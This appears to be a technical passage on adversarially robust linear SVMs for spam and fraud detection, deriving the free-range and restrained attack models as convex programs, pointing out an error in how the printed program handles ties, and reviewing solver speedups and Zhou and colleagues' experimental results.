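
The formula behaves worst at zero, which is a natural starting point for word counts because it means that the word is absent. If either the spam or the target lacks a word, the relative gap is 1, however small the actual difference. At Cδ = 1, the adversary then cannot add a word that his message lacks or remove even one occurrence of a word that the target lacks.

The choice of target affects how often this happens. The centroid has a positive value for every word that occurs anywhere in the legitimate training mail, so the only words the adversary cannot reduce are those that never occur there. A single legitimate email lacks most words, so an adversary who aims at one can change only the words it shares with his own message.

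With either target, Cδ = 1 excludes much of what spammers do, because it prevents them from adding words that their message lacks. Suppose "meeting" makes up 0.3% of the words at the target. With both constants at 1, a spammer whose message has the word at 0.1% may raise it to 0.2%, but a spammer whose message lacks the word may not use it at all. In the good-word attacks that Lowd and Meek studied, the original spam would not contain many of the added words. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Zhou (2017), in *Adversarial Learning: Mind Games with the Opponent*, themselves describe spammers who insert excerpts from daily newspapers.

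A smaller Cδ removes the ban. When a word is absent from one side, the adversary may cover a share Cξ·(1 − Cδ) of the gap, which is half at Cδ = 0.5 and Cξ = 1. A spammer can produce this movement by pasting in legitimate text if the features record each word's percentage of the message, as in Spambase. For example, a spammer might start with a 100-word message with "free" at 4% and no "meeting", then append 100 words of legitimate text with "meeting" at 2% and no "free". The combined message has "free" at 2% and "meeting" at 1%, so each word has moved halfway toward its level in the appended text.

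In general, if the appended text makes up a fraction f of the final message, each word's percentage moves a fraction f of the way toward its value in the benign target. This supports the basic idea of the restrained model, since a common attack moves spam in a straight line toward a benign target. But the fraction is the same for every word, including the missing ones. To allow for 100 appended words in this example, the learner must set Cδ to 0.5 or lower. To allow for 300, which would make up three quarters of the message, it must set Cδ to 0.25 or lower.

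If both the message and the target lack a word, the relative gap is zero divided by zero. It makes sense to leave the feature unchanged, because it already equals its target. A program that evaluates the formula literally could return an undefined value, and this would happen often in collections of short texts. The learner has to handle these entries separately, for example by setting their relative gap to zero.

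### Distance as a stand-in for lost usefulness

Zhou and colleagues justify the restrained limit by arguing that greater displacement "often entails loss of malicious utility". Their credit card example fits this argument well. Suppose a thief could spend $800 on a card whose owner normally spends $200. With both constants set to 1, the model lets him reduce his spending to as little as $560. That reduction loses him $240, and he would lose more if he moved closer to $200.

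The argument fails in the same example if the thief starts below the target. Suppose he plans a $1 purchase to check that the card works. Spending more would bring him closer to the cardholder's habits and also earn him more, so he loses nothing by moving. But the relative gap between 1 and 200 is about 0.99, so the model lets him add only about $2. The formula depends only on the two values, so it treats a change that helps the attacker the same as one that hurts him.

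Malware offers clearer cases of large changes that leave an attack intact. Kantarcioglu and Xi describe an attack on PDFrate, a classifier that detects malicious PDF files. The attackers inserted dummy content in a part of the file that PDF readers skip, which changed the features while the malicious code still worked. According to Kantarcioglu, Xi and Zhou, this cut the classifier's score from nearly 100% to about 33%. Small changes can also ruin an attack. If a spammer alters one character of his web address, the message's word counts hardly change, but nobody can reach his site.

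*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) proposes starting from the application instead. The designer should ask which features the attacker can manipulate and by how much, given that he cannot change correlated features independently and must keep the malicious sample working. The answers may or may not imply a limit on distance. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cybersecurity* (2021) notes that attacks on images typically make minor changes to the input, while attack samples in cybersecurity often have a different distribution from the training data. Assuming that the attacker stays close to his original data is therefore riskier for spam or malware than for images.

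Distance still matters to a spammer who appends text. Covering half of the gap to benign data takes as many new words as the original message had, and covering 90% takes nine times as many. His sales pitch remains intact, but fewer people may read far enough to find it. This drawback grows with the share of the gap he covers, which favours some limit on that share, though not one that varies from word to word with the relative gap.

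Zhou and colleagues allow separate constants for each feature, so the learner can use such knowledge. Their later survey of game-theoretic methods calls for similar judgement, since it recommends building classifiers on features that are costly or difficult for attackers to modify. To mark a feature as unchangeable, the learner sets its Cξ to 0. Setting its Cδ to 1 is not enough, because the point at 0.8 could still cover 40% of its gap. For a word that spammers can add freely, the learner can set Cδ to 0 and Cξ to 1, so the feature can move all the way to the target. Both choices depend on what the learner knows about spam, because the learner can't tell from the distance between two messages which words a spammer can change without defeating the message's purpose.

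## Training the two learners as convex programs

For a fixed classifier, finding the worst attack takes only a few sums. Training is harder because the worst attack changes with w, and standard solvers cannot handle a maximisation nested inside a minimisation. Zhou and colleagues removed the nesting with linear programming duality, a standard technique. This gives a quadratic program for each attack model, which is a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints.

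### From a nested problem to a single minimisation

As before, the adversary picks the allowed displacement that lowers the score most. Let t_i be the size of that drop for malicious point x_i:

t_i = max over δ in A(x_i) of −w·δ.

The worst-case loss is then max(0, 1 − s(x_i) + t_i).

For a fixed w, finding t_i is a linear program, since both the objective and the limits on δ are linear in δ. When w is also a variable, w·δ is a product of two unknowns, which convex solvers reject. The training problem is still convex in w, because −w·δ is linear in w for any fixed displacement δ, and the maximum of a set of linear functions is convex.

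Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program built from the same numbers. The dual of a maximisation is a minimisation. Here the original finds the most damaging displacement, and the dual uses the constraints to find the smallest upper bound on the damage. Because the dual is a minimisation, the learner can merge it with the minimisation over w and b.

### The free-range program

In the free-range model, every feature of a malicious point has a lower and an upper limit on its displacement. Give the lower limit a multiplier u_ij and the upper limit a multiplier v_ij, neither of them negative, and require u_ij − v_ij = w_j. Every allowed displacement then satisfies

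−w·δ = Σ_j (v_ij·δ_j − u_ij·δ_j) ≤ Cf Σ_j [v_ij(xmax_j − x_ij) + u_ij(x_ij − xmin_j)].

The equality substitutes v_ij − u_ij for −w_j, and the inequality replaces each δ_j with its limit. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound on t_i for any multipliers that meet the two conditions. By linear programming duality, the smallest such bound equals t_i whenever t_i is finite, which is always the case in a bounded feature box.

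With this bound in place of the inner maximum, the full program is

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξ_i

subject to, for every training point i and feature j,

ξ_i ≥ 0

ξ_i ≥ 1 − y_i(w·x_i + b) + t_i

t_i ≥ Cf Σ_j [v_ij(xmax_j − x_ij) + u_ij(x_ij − xmin_j)]

u_ij − v_ij = ½(1 + y_i)·w_j

u_ij ≥ 0, v_ij ≥ 0.

The solver optimizes over w, b, ξ_i, t_i, u_ij and v_ij, and the data and the learner's settings fix everything else. At the optimum, the slack variable ξ_i equals the point's worst-case hinge loss. It lets the program express the hinge with linear constraints. The factor ½(1 + y_i) is 1 for malicious points and 0 for benign ones, so for a benign point the solver can set all the multipliers and t_i to zero, which leaves the ordinary hinge loss.

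The program allows t_i to exceed its true value. A larger t_i can raise the loss but never lower it, so at the optimum t_i is exact wherever it affects the loss. It can be inexact for a malicious point whose score stays well above 1 even after the worst attack, because a slightly inflated t_i leaves that point's loss at zero. If the solver stops early but its multipliers satisfy the constraints, the true worst-case loss is no higher than the loss it reports.

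### The restrained program

The restrained model limits the product of the displacement and the gap to the target, so its constraints look different. Let r_ij be the share of the gap that point i may cover in feature j, and let e_ij = r_ij·(xt_ij − x_ij)². The objective and the two constraints on ξ_i stay the same, and the other constraints become

t_i ≥ Σ_j e_ij·u_ij

(v_ij − u_ij)·(xt_ij − x_ij) = ½(1 + y_i)·w_j

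u_ij ≥ 0, v_ij ≥ 0.

The variable u_ij corresponds to the limit on movement toward the target, and v_ij corresponds to the constraint that a feature may not move away from it. The bound on t_i doesn't contain v_ij because the limit in v_ij's constraint is zero.

### A shorter form

Zhou and colleagues left the multipliers for the solver to find, but one can work them out by hand. Split each weight into w_j = w⁺_j − w⁻_j, where w⁺_j is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and w⁻_j is its size if it is negative and zero otherwise. In the free-range program, u_ij = w⁺_j and v_ij = w⁻_j meet the conditions. Any other choice adds the same amount k to both multipliers, which raises the bound by Cf·k·(xmax_j − xmin_j). The best bound is therefore

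t_i = Cf Σ_j [w⁺_j(x_ij − xmin_j) + w⁻_j(xmax_j − x_ij)].

The same reasoning for the restrained program gives

t_i = Σ_j r_ij·max(0, w_j(x_ij − xt_ij)),

which is the drop in score found earlier by asking what the adversary would do. Written with the split weights, it is also linear:

t_i = Σ_j r_ij·[w⁺_j·max(0, x_ij − xt_ij) + w⁻_j·max(0, xt_ij − x_ij)].

The learner can substitute either formula into the hinge constraint of each malicious point and drop u_ij and v_ij. The solver then treats w⁺ and w⁻ as nonnegative variables. Increasing both by the same amount does not improve the solution, because it leaves w unchanged and can only increase t_i.

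The example with sales and office vocabulary provides a check. The malicious point is (0.8, 0.3), the classifier is s(x) = x₁ − x₂, and both features run from 0 to 1. The split weights are w⁺ = (1, 0) and w⁻ = (0, 1). At Cf = 0.3 the free-range formula gives

t = 0.3 × (0.8 + 0.7) = 0.45,

which lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.05, as moving the point to its worst position did. The multipliers u = (1.2, 0) and v = (0.2, 1) also satisfy the constraints, but they give a bound of 0.51. A learner who stopped there would overestimate the attack by 0.06.

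For the restrained attack with target (0.2, 0.7) and both constants at 1, the shares are 0.4 and 0.6, so

t = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48,

and the score falls to 0.02. The printed program reaches the same value by a longer route. Its e values are 0.144 and 0.096, its optimal u values are 1.67 and 2.5, and each product is 0.24.

Both formulas are weighted L1 penalties, which multiply the absolute value of each weight by a factor and add up the results. In the free-range model, the factor on |w_j| is the distance that the adversary can move feature j to lower the score. Positive weights are therefore penalised more heavily on features with high values in spam, and negative weights on features with low values. The restrained model penalises a weight only if moving its feature toward the target lowers the score. If a spam message contains more links than the target, a positive weight on links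 adds to the penalty for that message, but a negative weight does not.

The AD-SVM penalties sit inside the hinge loss and differ between malicious points, whereas ordinary L1 regularisation adds a single penalty to the objective regardless of the data. A message that scores 3, and whose score an attacker can lower by at most 1.5, contributes no loss, so its penalty has no effect on training. If the attacker could lower the score by 2.5, the worst-case score would be 0.5 and the message would contribute a loss of 0.5.

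Separate budgets for each feature fit into the same formulas without adding variables. In the free-range formula, the budget for lowering feature j multiplies its w⁺_j term, and the budget for raising it multiplies its w⁻_j term. In the restrained formula, separate constants change only the shares r_ij.

### The size of the two forms

The printed programs have two multipliers for every feature of every training point, including the benign points that the adversary can't move. Zhou and colleagues trained on 10% of half of Spambase, about 230 emails. For web spam, they used 2% of half of 350,000 pages, which is 3,500 pages with 254 features each.

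| | Spambase | Web spam |
|---|---|---|
| Training points | 230 | 3,500 |
| Features | 57 | 254 |
| Multipliers in the printed program | 26,220 | 1,778,000 |
| Equations linking them to w | 13,110 | 889,000 |
| Variables for w⁺ and w⁻ in the shorter form | 114 | 508 |

Both forms also include b and one slack variable per point. Leaving out the multipliers for benign points would shrink the Spambase program by about 60%, but it would still grow with every new spam message, whereas the number of split weights depends only on the number of features.

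The free-range program can be smaller still. Every malicious point's attacked score is (1 − Cf)·s(x) + Cf·s(c), with the same worst corner c for all of them. The learner can introduce a single variable m for the score of that corner and write the constraints for the malicious points as

ξ_i ≥ 1 − (1 − Cf)(w·x_i + b) − Cf·m

m ≤ b + Σ_j (w⁺_j·xmin_j − w⁻_j·xmax_j).

Apart from the split weights, the free-range program is a linear SVM with one extra variable and one extra constraint. The restrained model has no equivalent form because the shares differ from point to point.

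Zhou and colleagues do not explain why they trained on such a small part of the web spam data. The size of the program is a plausible reason, since the full training half would have needed about 89 million multipliers.

### When a point already equals its target

The printed restrained program contains an error that the free-range program does not share. If a malicious point and its target have the same value in feature j, the gap is zero and the constraint

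(v_ij − u_ij)·(xt_ij − x_ij) = w_j

becomes 0 = w_j. A single tie in a single malicious training point therefore forces the weight of that feature to zero for the whole classifier.

This happens because the printed training problem omits the limit |δ_j| ≤ |xt_j − x_j|. Without that limit, the adversary can change a tied feature by any amount, and only a zero weight on that feature protects the learner.

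Words that occur only in spam are the worst affected. The benign centroid has a value of zero for such a word, and so does every spam message that lacks it. Unless all the spam in the training set contains the word, at least one message ties with the target, and the classifier has to ignore some of its clearest evidence. (Giving the undefined share r_ij a valid value, as suggested earlier, does not remove the constraint.)

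Suppose every legitimate email contains "lottery" zero times and "free" once, so the target is (0, 1). One spam message has the counts (2, 1) and another has (0, 3). An ordinary SVM separates them from the legitimate mail with weights (1, 1) and b = −2. The second spam message has the same "lottery" count as the target, and the first has the same "free" count, so the printed program forces both weights to zero and every message gets the same label. This happens even at Cξ = 0, where the adversary cannot move anything and the program should reduce to an ordinary SVM.

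The shorter form handles the same data correctly, because a tie contributes zero to t_i and places no condition on the weight. With both constants at 1, the attacker cannot reduce "lottery" in the first message but can reduce "free" from 3 to 2 in the second. If C is large enough to keep every point out of the margin, the learner gets weights (1, 2) and b = −3. The legitimate emails then score −1, and both spam messages score 1 after the worst attack.

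Near-ties cause numerical trouble in the printed program. If the gap is 0.001 and the weight is −1, the multiplier u_ij may have to be 1,000 while e_ij is at most 0.000001. Solvers have limited precision and tend to do badly with numbers of such different sizes. The shorter form uses the gap itself and never divides by it.

The error's effect on the published results is unclear. With a centroid target, a word causes a tie at zero only if it is missing from all the legitimate training mail. The Spambase training samples held roughly 139 legitimate emails, and a word that occurs in 1% of legitimate mail would be missing from all of them about a quarter of the time. With a single legitimate email as the target, ties at zero would be so common that the printed program would lose most of its word features. Zhou and colleagues report similar results for random benign targets. If those results include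 Spambase, their code probably treated ties differently from the printed program.

### Software

Zhou and colleagues wrote AD-SVM in CVX, a MATLAB package that accepts convex problems in close to standard mathematical notation and passes them to a general-purpose solver. For comparison, they used the machine-learning toolkit Weka to train an ordinary SVM and a one-class SVM, which learns from a single class. After training, AD-SVM uses only w and b, so it classifies a new message as quickly as any other linear SVM.

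The Computational Economics Research Lab's *Adversarial Machine Learning Library (AML)* (2016), a Python package known as adlib, provides related methods, with game-theoretic learners and simulated adversaries. It relies on versions 0.4 to 0.4.11 of CVXPY, a Python counterpart of CVX. The code was last changed in October 2018, according to *Game-Theoretic Adversarial Machine Learning Library*, its entry in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects. The code for a later SVM defence, *lid svm*, refers users to adlib for three attacks.

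Anyone who uses a restrained learner, from adlib or elsewhere, should test how it treats ties. The two-word example above is enough for this test. At Cξ = 0, a correct implementation returns weights of (1, 1), while a literal copy of the printed program returns zeros or fails when it divides zero by zero.

### Faster solvers

General-purpose solvers become slow as problems grow, even when the formulation is compact. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) studied linear models whose training points can move up to a fixed distance. On the genomes of 504 wheat lines, the paper's solver finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day. This was a regression task, so the times do not transfer directly to spam filters.

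For classification, Ribeiro and colleagues replace the penalty in every point's loss with one shared variable and constrain it to be at least as large as the penalty. The variable m in the compact free-range program plays a similar role. The usual method, borrowed from deep learning, repeatedly computes the worst displacement for the current weights and adjusts the weights a little. For a linear model it finds each displacement exactly, but kinks in the objective where a weight changes sign slow it down. Its guaranteed error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Ribeiro and colleagues improve this to 1/k by moving the kinks into the constraint, or to 1/k² with an accelerated version. To cut the guaranteed error by a factor of 100, the usual method needs 10,000 times as many steps, while the accelerated version needs 10 times as many.

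Their classification method requires a smooth loss, so it can use the squared hinge loss but not the plain hinge. One could probably adapt the method to the free-range attack by squaring the hinge loss, but would need to rederive the step that enforces the constraint so that it works for the feature box.

Another way to save time is to discard training points that cannot affect the result. Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines*, did this for an SVM in which every point, malicious or benign, can move up to a distance ρ_i in any direction. Its worst-case loss is

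max(0, 1 − y_i·(w·x_i) + ρ_i‖w‖),

with b absorbed into w as the weight of a constant feature. This has the same structure as the AD-SVM loss, with ρ_i‖w‖ in place of t_i.

During training, Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm compares the current objective value with a lower bound from the dual problem. If the two differ by G, the optimal weights lie within √(2G) of the current ones. The algorithm then removes points whose worst-case score is on the safe side of the margin for all weights within that distance, since these points don't affect the optimum. On Spambase, screening determined the status of 89.3% to 99.8% of the points, depending on the settings, and made training 1.54 to 9.85 times faster. The baseline was a general-purpose solver called through CVXPY, so the speedup over a specialised solver could be smaller.

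The screening argument requires only a convex penalty and a limit on how fast it can change with w. Both AD-SVM penalties meet these conditions, because a unit change in w changes t_i by at most the length of the longest allowed displacement. The method should therefore work for AD-SVM if the learner also absorbs b into w, though Nguyen and colleagues tested only the version with a fixed distance.

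### Why the derivation needs a linear classifier

Many SVMs use a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two points are. The score of a new point is b plus a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points. This is equivalent to mapping every point into a space with many more dimensions and training a linear SVM there, so the boundary can be curved in the original space.

The first step of the derivation fails for a curved boundary, because the change in score is no longer w·δ. Suppose a filter flags unusually short and unusually long messages, with the score 4(x − 0.5)² − 0.2 for a length x between 0 and 1. A spam message at 0.9 scores 0.44. The adversary does best by shortening it to 0.5, where it scores −0.2, because shortening it further raises the score. The lowest score is inside the allowed range, not at one end, so the direction that lowers the score depends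 on the message's length. With a Gaussian kernel, which sums a bump or dip centered on each support vector, the score can have many separate low points. Finding the lowest may be hard, and the linear programming dual doesn't apply.

One way around this is to let the adversary move points in the mapped space, where the classifier is still linear. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) does this and solves the inner maximisation exactly. Its experiments also found strong robustness to changes in the original inputs. *A Robust Support Vector Machine Approach for Raman COVID-19 Data Classification* (2025) converts a limit on changes to the inputs into a distance in the mapped space, using formulas for common kernels. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), moving an input by a distance d moves its image by √(2 − 2·exp(−γd²)).

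This conversion gives the adversary too much freedom. With a Gaussian kernel, every input maps to a point at distance 1 from the origin, but the ball around such a point also contains points at other distances, which no input can produce. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) calls such limits "often over-conservative" and describes adversarial training of kernel machines as an open problem. It proposes minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss for changes to the inputs themselves, but says the resulting problem may not be convex.

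A ball in the mapped space also has no separate direction for each original feature, so the learner can no longer specify that spammers may add "meeting" but not remove links, or that each word's value may move only part of the way toward a benign target. Those limits distinguish the free-range and restrained attacks from a simple limit on distance, and a linear classifier can handle them exactly.

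## How the attack model changes margins and conservativeness

The free-range and restrained models use different formulas, but both affect the classifier only through the worst positions that malicious points can reach. The learner moves the boundary toward the benign data to keep it clear of those positions. The original margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point before any attack, and the worst-case margin is that distance after the adversary's most damaging allowed move. Conservativeness is the accuracy that the learner loses when the real attack is weaker than the one assumed. The learner can compute both margins from the training data, but conservativeness also depends on future data and what attackers do.

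### Where the boundary goes

In the one-feature example, the benign point is at 0.2, the malicious point is at 0.8 and the feature runs from 0 to 1. If C is at least 62, the learner keeps both points out of the margin under every attack in the table below. The boundary then lies halfway between the benign point and the worst-case position of the malicious point, and w is 2 divided by the distance between those two positions. The restrained rows use the benign point as the target and set Cξ to 1. The last column is calculated on the assumption that future legitimate messages are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4.

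| Assumed attack | Worst malicious position | Boundary | Worst-case gap | w | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0% |
| Cf = 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 5.6 | 5% |
| Cδ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 5.6 | 5% |
| Cf = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 25% |
| Cδ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 11.1 | 27.5% |

The free-range model at Cf = 0.3 and the restrained model at Cδ = 1 give the same classifier, and the last two rows are nearly the same. It is therefore hard to predict the classifier from the name of the attack model alone.

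In every row, the original margin and the worst-case margin both equal half the gap, because the benign point cannot move and no other point is closer to the boundary. The same holds for any data that the learner can still separate under the assumed attack, since the widest margin always touches a benign point. All of the added protection is on the malicious side, where the boundary's distance from the original point grows from 0.3 in the first row to 0.51 in the last. Its distance from the benign point shrinks from 0.3 to 0.09.

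The margins don't determine the number of false alarms. If no legitimate message went above 0.25, none of these boundaries would block legitimate mail. Kantarcioglu and Xi advise placing the boundary close to the benign class, but not so close that it causes too many false positives. In their two-feature illustration, the adversarial SVM blocks most attacks and misclassifies a few benign points. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) similarly raises the score needed for a favourable decision, to account for people who alter their features to obtain one.

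In the table, w grows because the score has to rise from −1 to 1 across a narrower gap, so a larger w does not mean a safer classifier. With a smaller C, the learner eventually allows some loss instead of increasing w further. At C = 50, w reaches 10 at Cf = 0.5, falls to 6 at Cf = 0.6 and reaches zero at Cf = 0.75, where the two points coincide. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) reports a related effect in an SVM trained on wine data, where increasing the assumed uncertainty changed test accuracy much as lowering C does in an ordinary SVM. But that model lets the points of both classes move, whereas AD-SVM also shifts the boundary toward one class.

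With more than one feature, the boundary can tilt as well as shift. *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (2020) introduced the term "robust max-margin" for a classifier that maximises the margin on perturbed data. To find it, the learner replaces each point with the set of positions it could reach, then looks for the widest margin between the enlarged classes. In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, Feng and Paudice (2026) show that the robust max-margin direction differs from the ordinary max-margin direction. They also prove that the same geometry applies beyond SVMs, since logistic regression adversarially trained with gradient descent at any constant step size converges to the robust direction, provided that the enlarged classes remain separable.

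In the two-feature example, with the malicious point at (0.8, 0.3) and the benign point at (0.2, 0.7), an ordinary SVM gives sales vocabulary 1.5 times the weight of office vocabulary. The ratio rises to 1.9 at Cf = 0.3 and 4 at Cf = 0.5 because the free-range adversary closes the gap in office vocabulary sooner. Under the restrained model with Cδ = 1, the ratio is 2.25, so Cf = 0.3 and Cδ = 1, which gave identical classifiers with one feature, give slightly different ones with two. With Cξ = 1, lowering Cδ to 0.5 halves what remains of both gaps, so the ratio stays at 2.25.

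### When one attack model contains another

Suppose attack model B allows every displacement of each malicious point that attack model A allows. For any fixed w and b, the worst loss under B is at least as large as under A, because the adversary can still make any move allowed under A. The training objective is therefore at least as high under B for every classifier, and so is its minimum.

Free-range sets grow with Cf if all the points lie inside the feature box. Restrained sets grow as Cδ falls or Cξ rises, provided the target stays the same. The free-range set contains the restrained one if, for every feature j, Cf times the distance from x_j to the edge of the box on the target's side is at least r_j·|xt_j − x_j|, the furthest the restrained adversary can move that feature. In the one-feature example at Cδ = 1, the restrained adversary can move the point down by up to 0.24, and the point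 is 0.8 above the bottom of the box, so the free-range set contains the restrained one once Cf reaches 0.3. At Cf = 0.2, neither set contains the other, because the free-range adversary can reach any value from 0.64 to 0.84 and the restrained one any value from 0.56 to 0.8.

In the boundary table, where no point incurs a loss, the objective is ½w². It rises from 5.6 without an attack to 15.4 for both Cf = 0.3 and Cδ = 1, then to 50 and 61.7. The free-range set at Cf = 0.3 is strictly larger than the restrained set at Cδ = 1 because it also allows the point to rise, but this doesn't help the adversary. The optimal objective can't exceed 2C times the number of training points in the smaller class, because giving every case the larger class's label achieves that value under any attack. Once the optimum reaches this ceiling, assuming a stronger attack doesn't change it.

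*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) distinguishes "consistent" attacks, which fool the classifier without changing the score that determines the true label. Consistent attacks up to a given size are a subset of all attacks up to that size, so they cannot cause more worst-case errors than the full set. The usual measure of robust error may therefore include cases in which the attacker has changed the example's true label.

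Accuracy need not follow the same order as the objective. A learner that assumes a stronger attack may do better against strong attackers and worse against mild ones. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) describes this as a general problem in robust optimization, where an uncertainty set that is too large leads to pessimistic decisions and one that is too small may leave out what actually happens. It adds that researchers have paid less attention to excessive caution than to making the set large enough.

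### The accuracy cost of a robust linear classifier

When the boundary only shifts, the loss of accuracy on unattacked data depends on how far apart the classes are. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have the same spread and a single feature, and the boundary moves 40% of the way from the midpoint between their means to the benign mean. Accuracy falls by about 0.4 percentage points if the means are 8 standard deviations apart, and by 1.9 points, from 84.1% to 82.2%, if they are 2 standard deviations apart.

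Tilting the boundary has a cost of its own. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best direction for two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and covariance matrix Σ. Without an attack, the most accurate classifier has the weights Σ⁻¹μ. If the adversary can move any point, of either class, by up to a distance R, the most robust classifier has the weights

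(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖ = R

and I is the identity matrix. The learner in effect adds τ to the variance of every feature. This matters most for features that vary little within a class, which an ordinary classifier trusts even if the gap between the class means is small.

Suppose the first feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in one class, and the second has mean 0.3 and variance 0.1. The ordinary classifier gives the second feature three times the weight of the first and is right 91.6% of the time. Against an attack with R = 0.55, τ is about 0.9, and the robust classifier gives the second feature only 0.57 times the weight of the first. It is right 70% of the time under the worst attack, compared with 55% for the ordinary classifier, but its accuracy without an attack falls to 87.5%. More data would not remove this loss, because both classifiers use the true means and variances. If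 the features were uncorrelated and equally variable, both classifiers would have the same direction, and robustness would not reduce accuracy without an attack. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, likewise found directions that a learner can defend without losing accuracy.

Part of the accuracy lost to robustness comes from requiring a straight boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, cite earlier constructions in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. They prove that if the boundary can take any shape, an attack of size ε separates the robust boundary from the most accurate one by a distance at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. However, their guarantee for finite data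 requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features, so it is of little use for a filter with dozens of features.

Another part comes from guarding against every possible change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that, for Gaussian classes with many features, a linear classifier loses almost no accuracy if it may ignore an arbitrarily small share of perturbations, but the loss remains if it must withstand all of them. Ignoring rare perturbations is reasonable when changes are random, but a spammer who can probe the filter will look for the ones it ignores. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives an explicit curve for the trade-off when the learner limits how much ordinary accuracy to give up. It also shows that, in some settings, a method with the best possible guarantee on ordinary data must have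 a worse one under attack.

These theories mostly assume that the adversary moves points in both classes by a fixed distance. In AD-SVM, the adversary moves only malicious points, and the distance varies from point to point. The theories therefore explain why robustness can involve a trade-off, but they do not predict its size for a particular Cf or Cδ.

### How Zhou and colleagues simulated attacks

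Zhou and colleagues used one procedure for all their experiments. For each malicious test point x, they picked a benign test point z at random and moved x to

x + f_attack·(z − x).

The experiments compared AD-SVM with an ordinary SVM and a one-class SVM at f_attack values of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. They measured accuracy, which treats blocking a legitimate message and missing a spam message as equally bad.

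The simulated attack moves malicious points part of the way toward benign data, as the restrained model assumes, although the paper describes the attack as unlike either model and chosen "so that the results are not biased". Because the score is linear, the attack lowers scores on average by as much as moving every feature a fraction f_attack of the way to the centroid. The restrained model allows that movement at Cδ = 0 and Cξ = f_attack. The free-range model instead assumes movement toward the worst corner of the feature box, where no simulated attack moves points.

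The simulated attacker also ignores the classifier, moving every feature toward z even when this raises the score. Accuracy under a single attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst one, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains for image classifiers. *DRIFT* (2025) warns that tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence can overestimate security. The 2012 figures measure resistance to an attacker who imitates benign data without using the classifier, and one who had learned the signs of the weights could do better.

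At f_attack = 1, every malicious point lands exactly on a benign point, so a classifier has to give both the same label. If it correctly labels a share p of the benign points, it will on average correctly label a share 1 − p of the malicious ones. With classes of equal size, its average accuracy is one half for any p. Every classifier in the synthetic experiments scores 0.500 at this strength, so those results cannot be used to distinguish a good defence from a bad one.

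### Well-separated data

For their synthetic tests, Zhou and colleagues drew two classes from two-dimensional Gaussian distributions and averaged the results over 100 runs. In the first data set, the classes are far apart. The restrained learners used Cξ = 1 and a range of Cδ values. The table lists the learners from the mildest assumed attack to the harshest, an order inferred from their results.

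| Learner | f_attack = 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.751 | 0.502 |
| Cδ = 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.505 |
| Cf = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.512 |
| Cδ = 0.7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.567 |
| Cf = 0.3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.641 |
| Cδ = 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Cf = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.930 |
| Cδ = 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.954 |
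| Cf = 0.7 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
| Cδ = 0.1 | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| Cf = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Zhou and colleagues do not report how much their results varied between runs. The ordinary SVM scores 0.751 at f_attack = 0.5 in one table and 0.748 in another, so differences of a few thousandths mean little.

The ordinary SVM classifies all the unattacked data correctly, and the attack leaves benign points alone, so its score of 0.751 means it still flags about half of the malicious points. This is expected when the boundary is halfway between the classes and the attack moves malicious points halfway. AD-SVM at Cf = 0.3 flags about 99% of the malicious points, with no measurable loss of accuracy on unattacked data. The one-class SVM does worse than the ordinary SVM, scoring 0.873 at f_attack = 0.3 and 0.500 at f_attack = 0.5.

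The free-range and restrained rows almost always alternate. Down the table, accuracy without an attack never rises, while accuracy at f_attack = 0.5 and 0.7 rises to a peak and then falls. On this data, the two models behave like two scales for the same setting. The free-range learner with Cf = 0.5 and the restrained learner with Cδ = 0.3 perform similarly. The free-range learner is 0.002 more accurate without an attack, and the restrained learner is 0.024 more accurate at f_attack = 0.7.

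This makes it hard to conclude that the restrained model is more robust. Averaged over the four attack strengths in the table, its best setting scores 0.984 and the best free-range setting scores 0.980. Averaged over all five settings, the restrained and free-range models score 0.905 and 0.825 respectively, but the free-range average rises to 0.907 when Cf = 0.9, where the learner gives every input the same label, is excluded.

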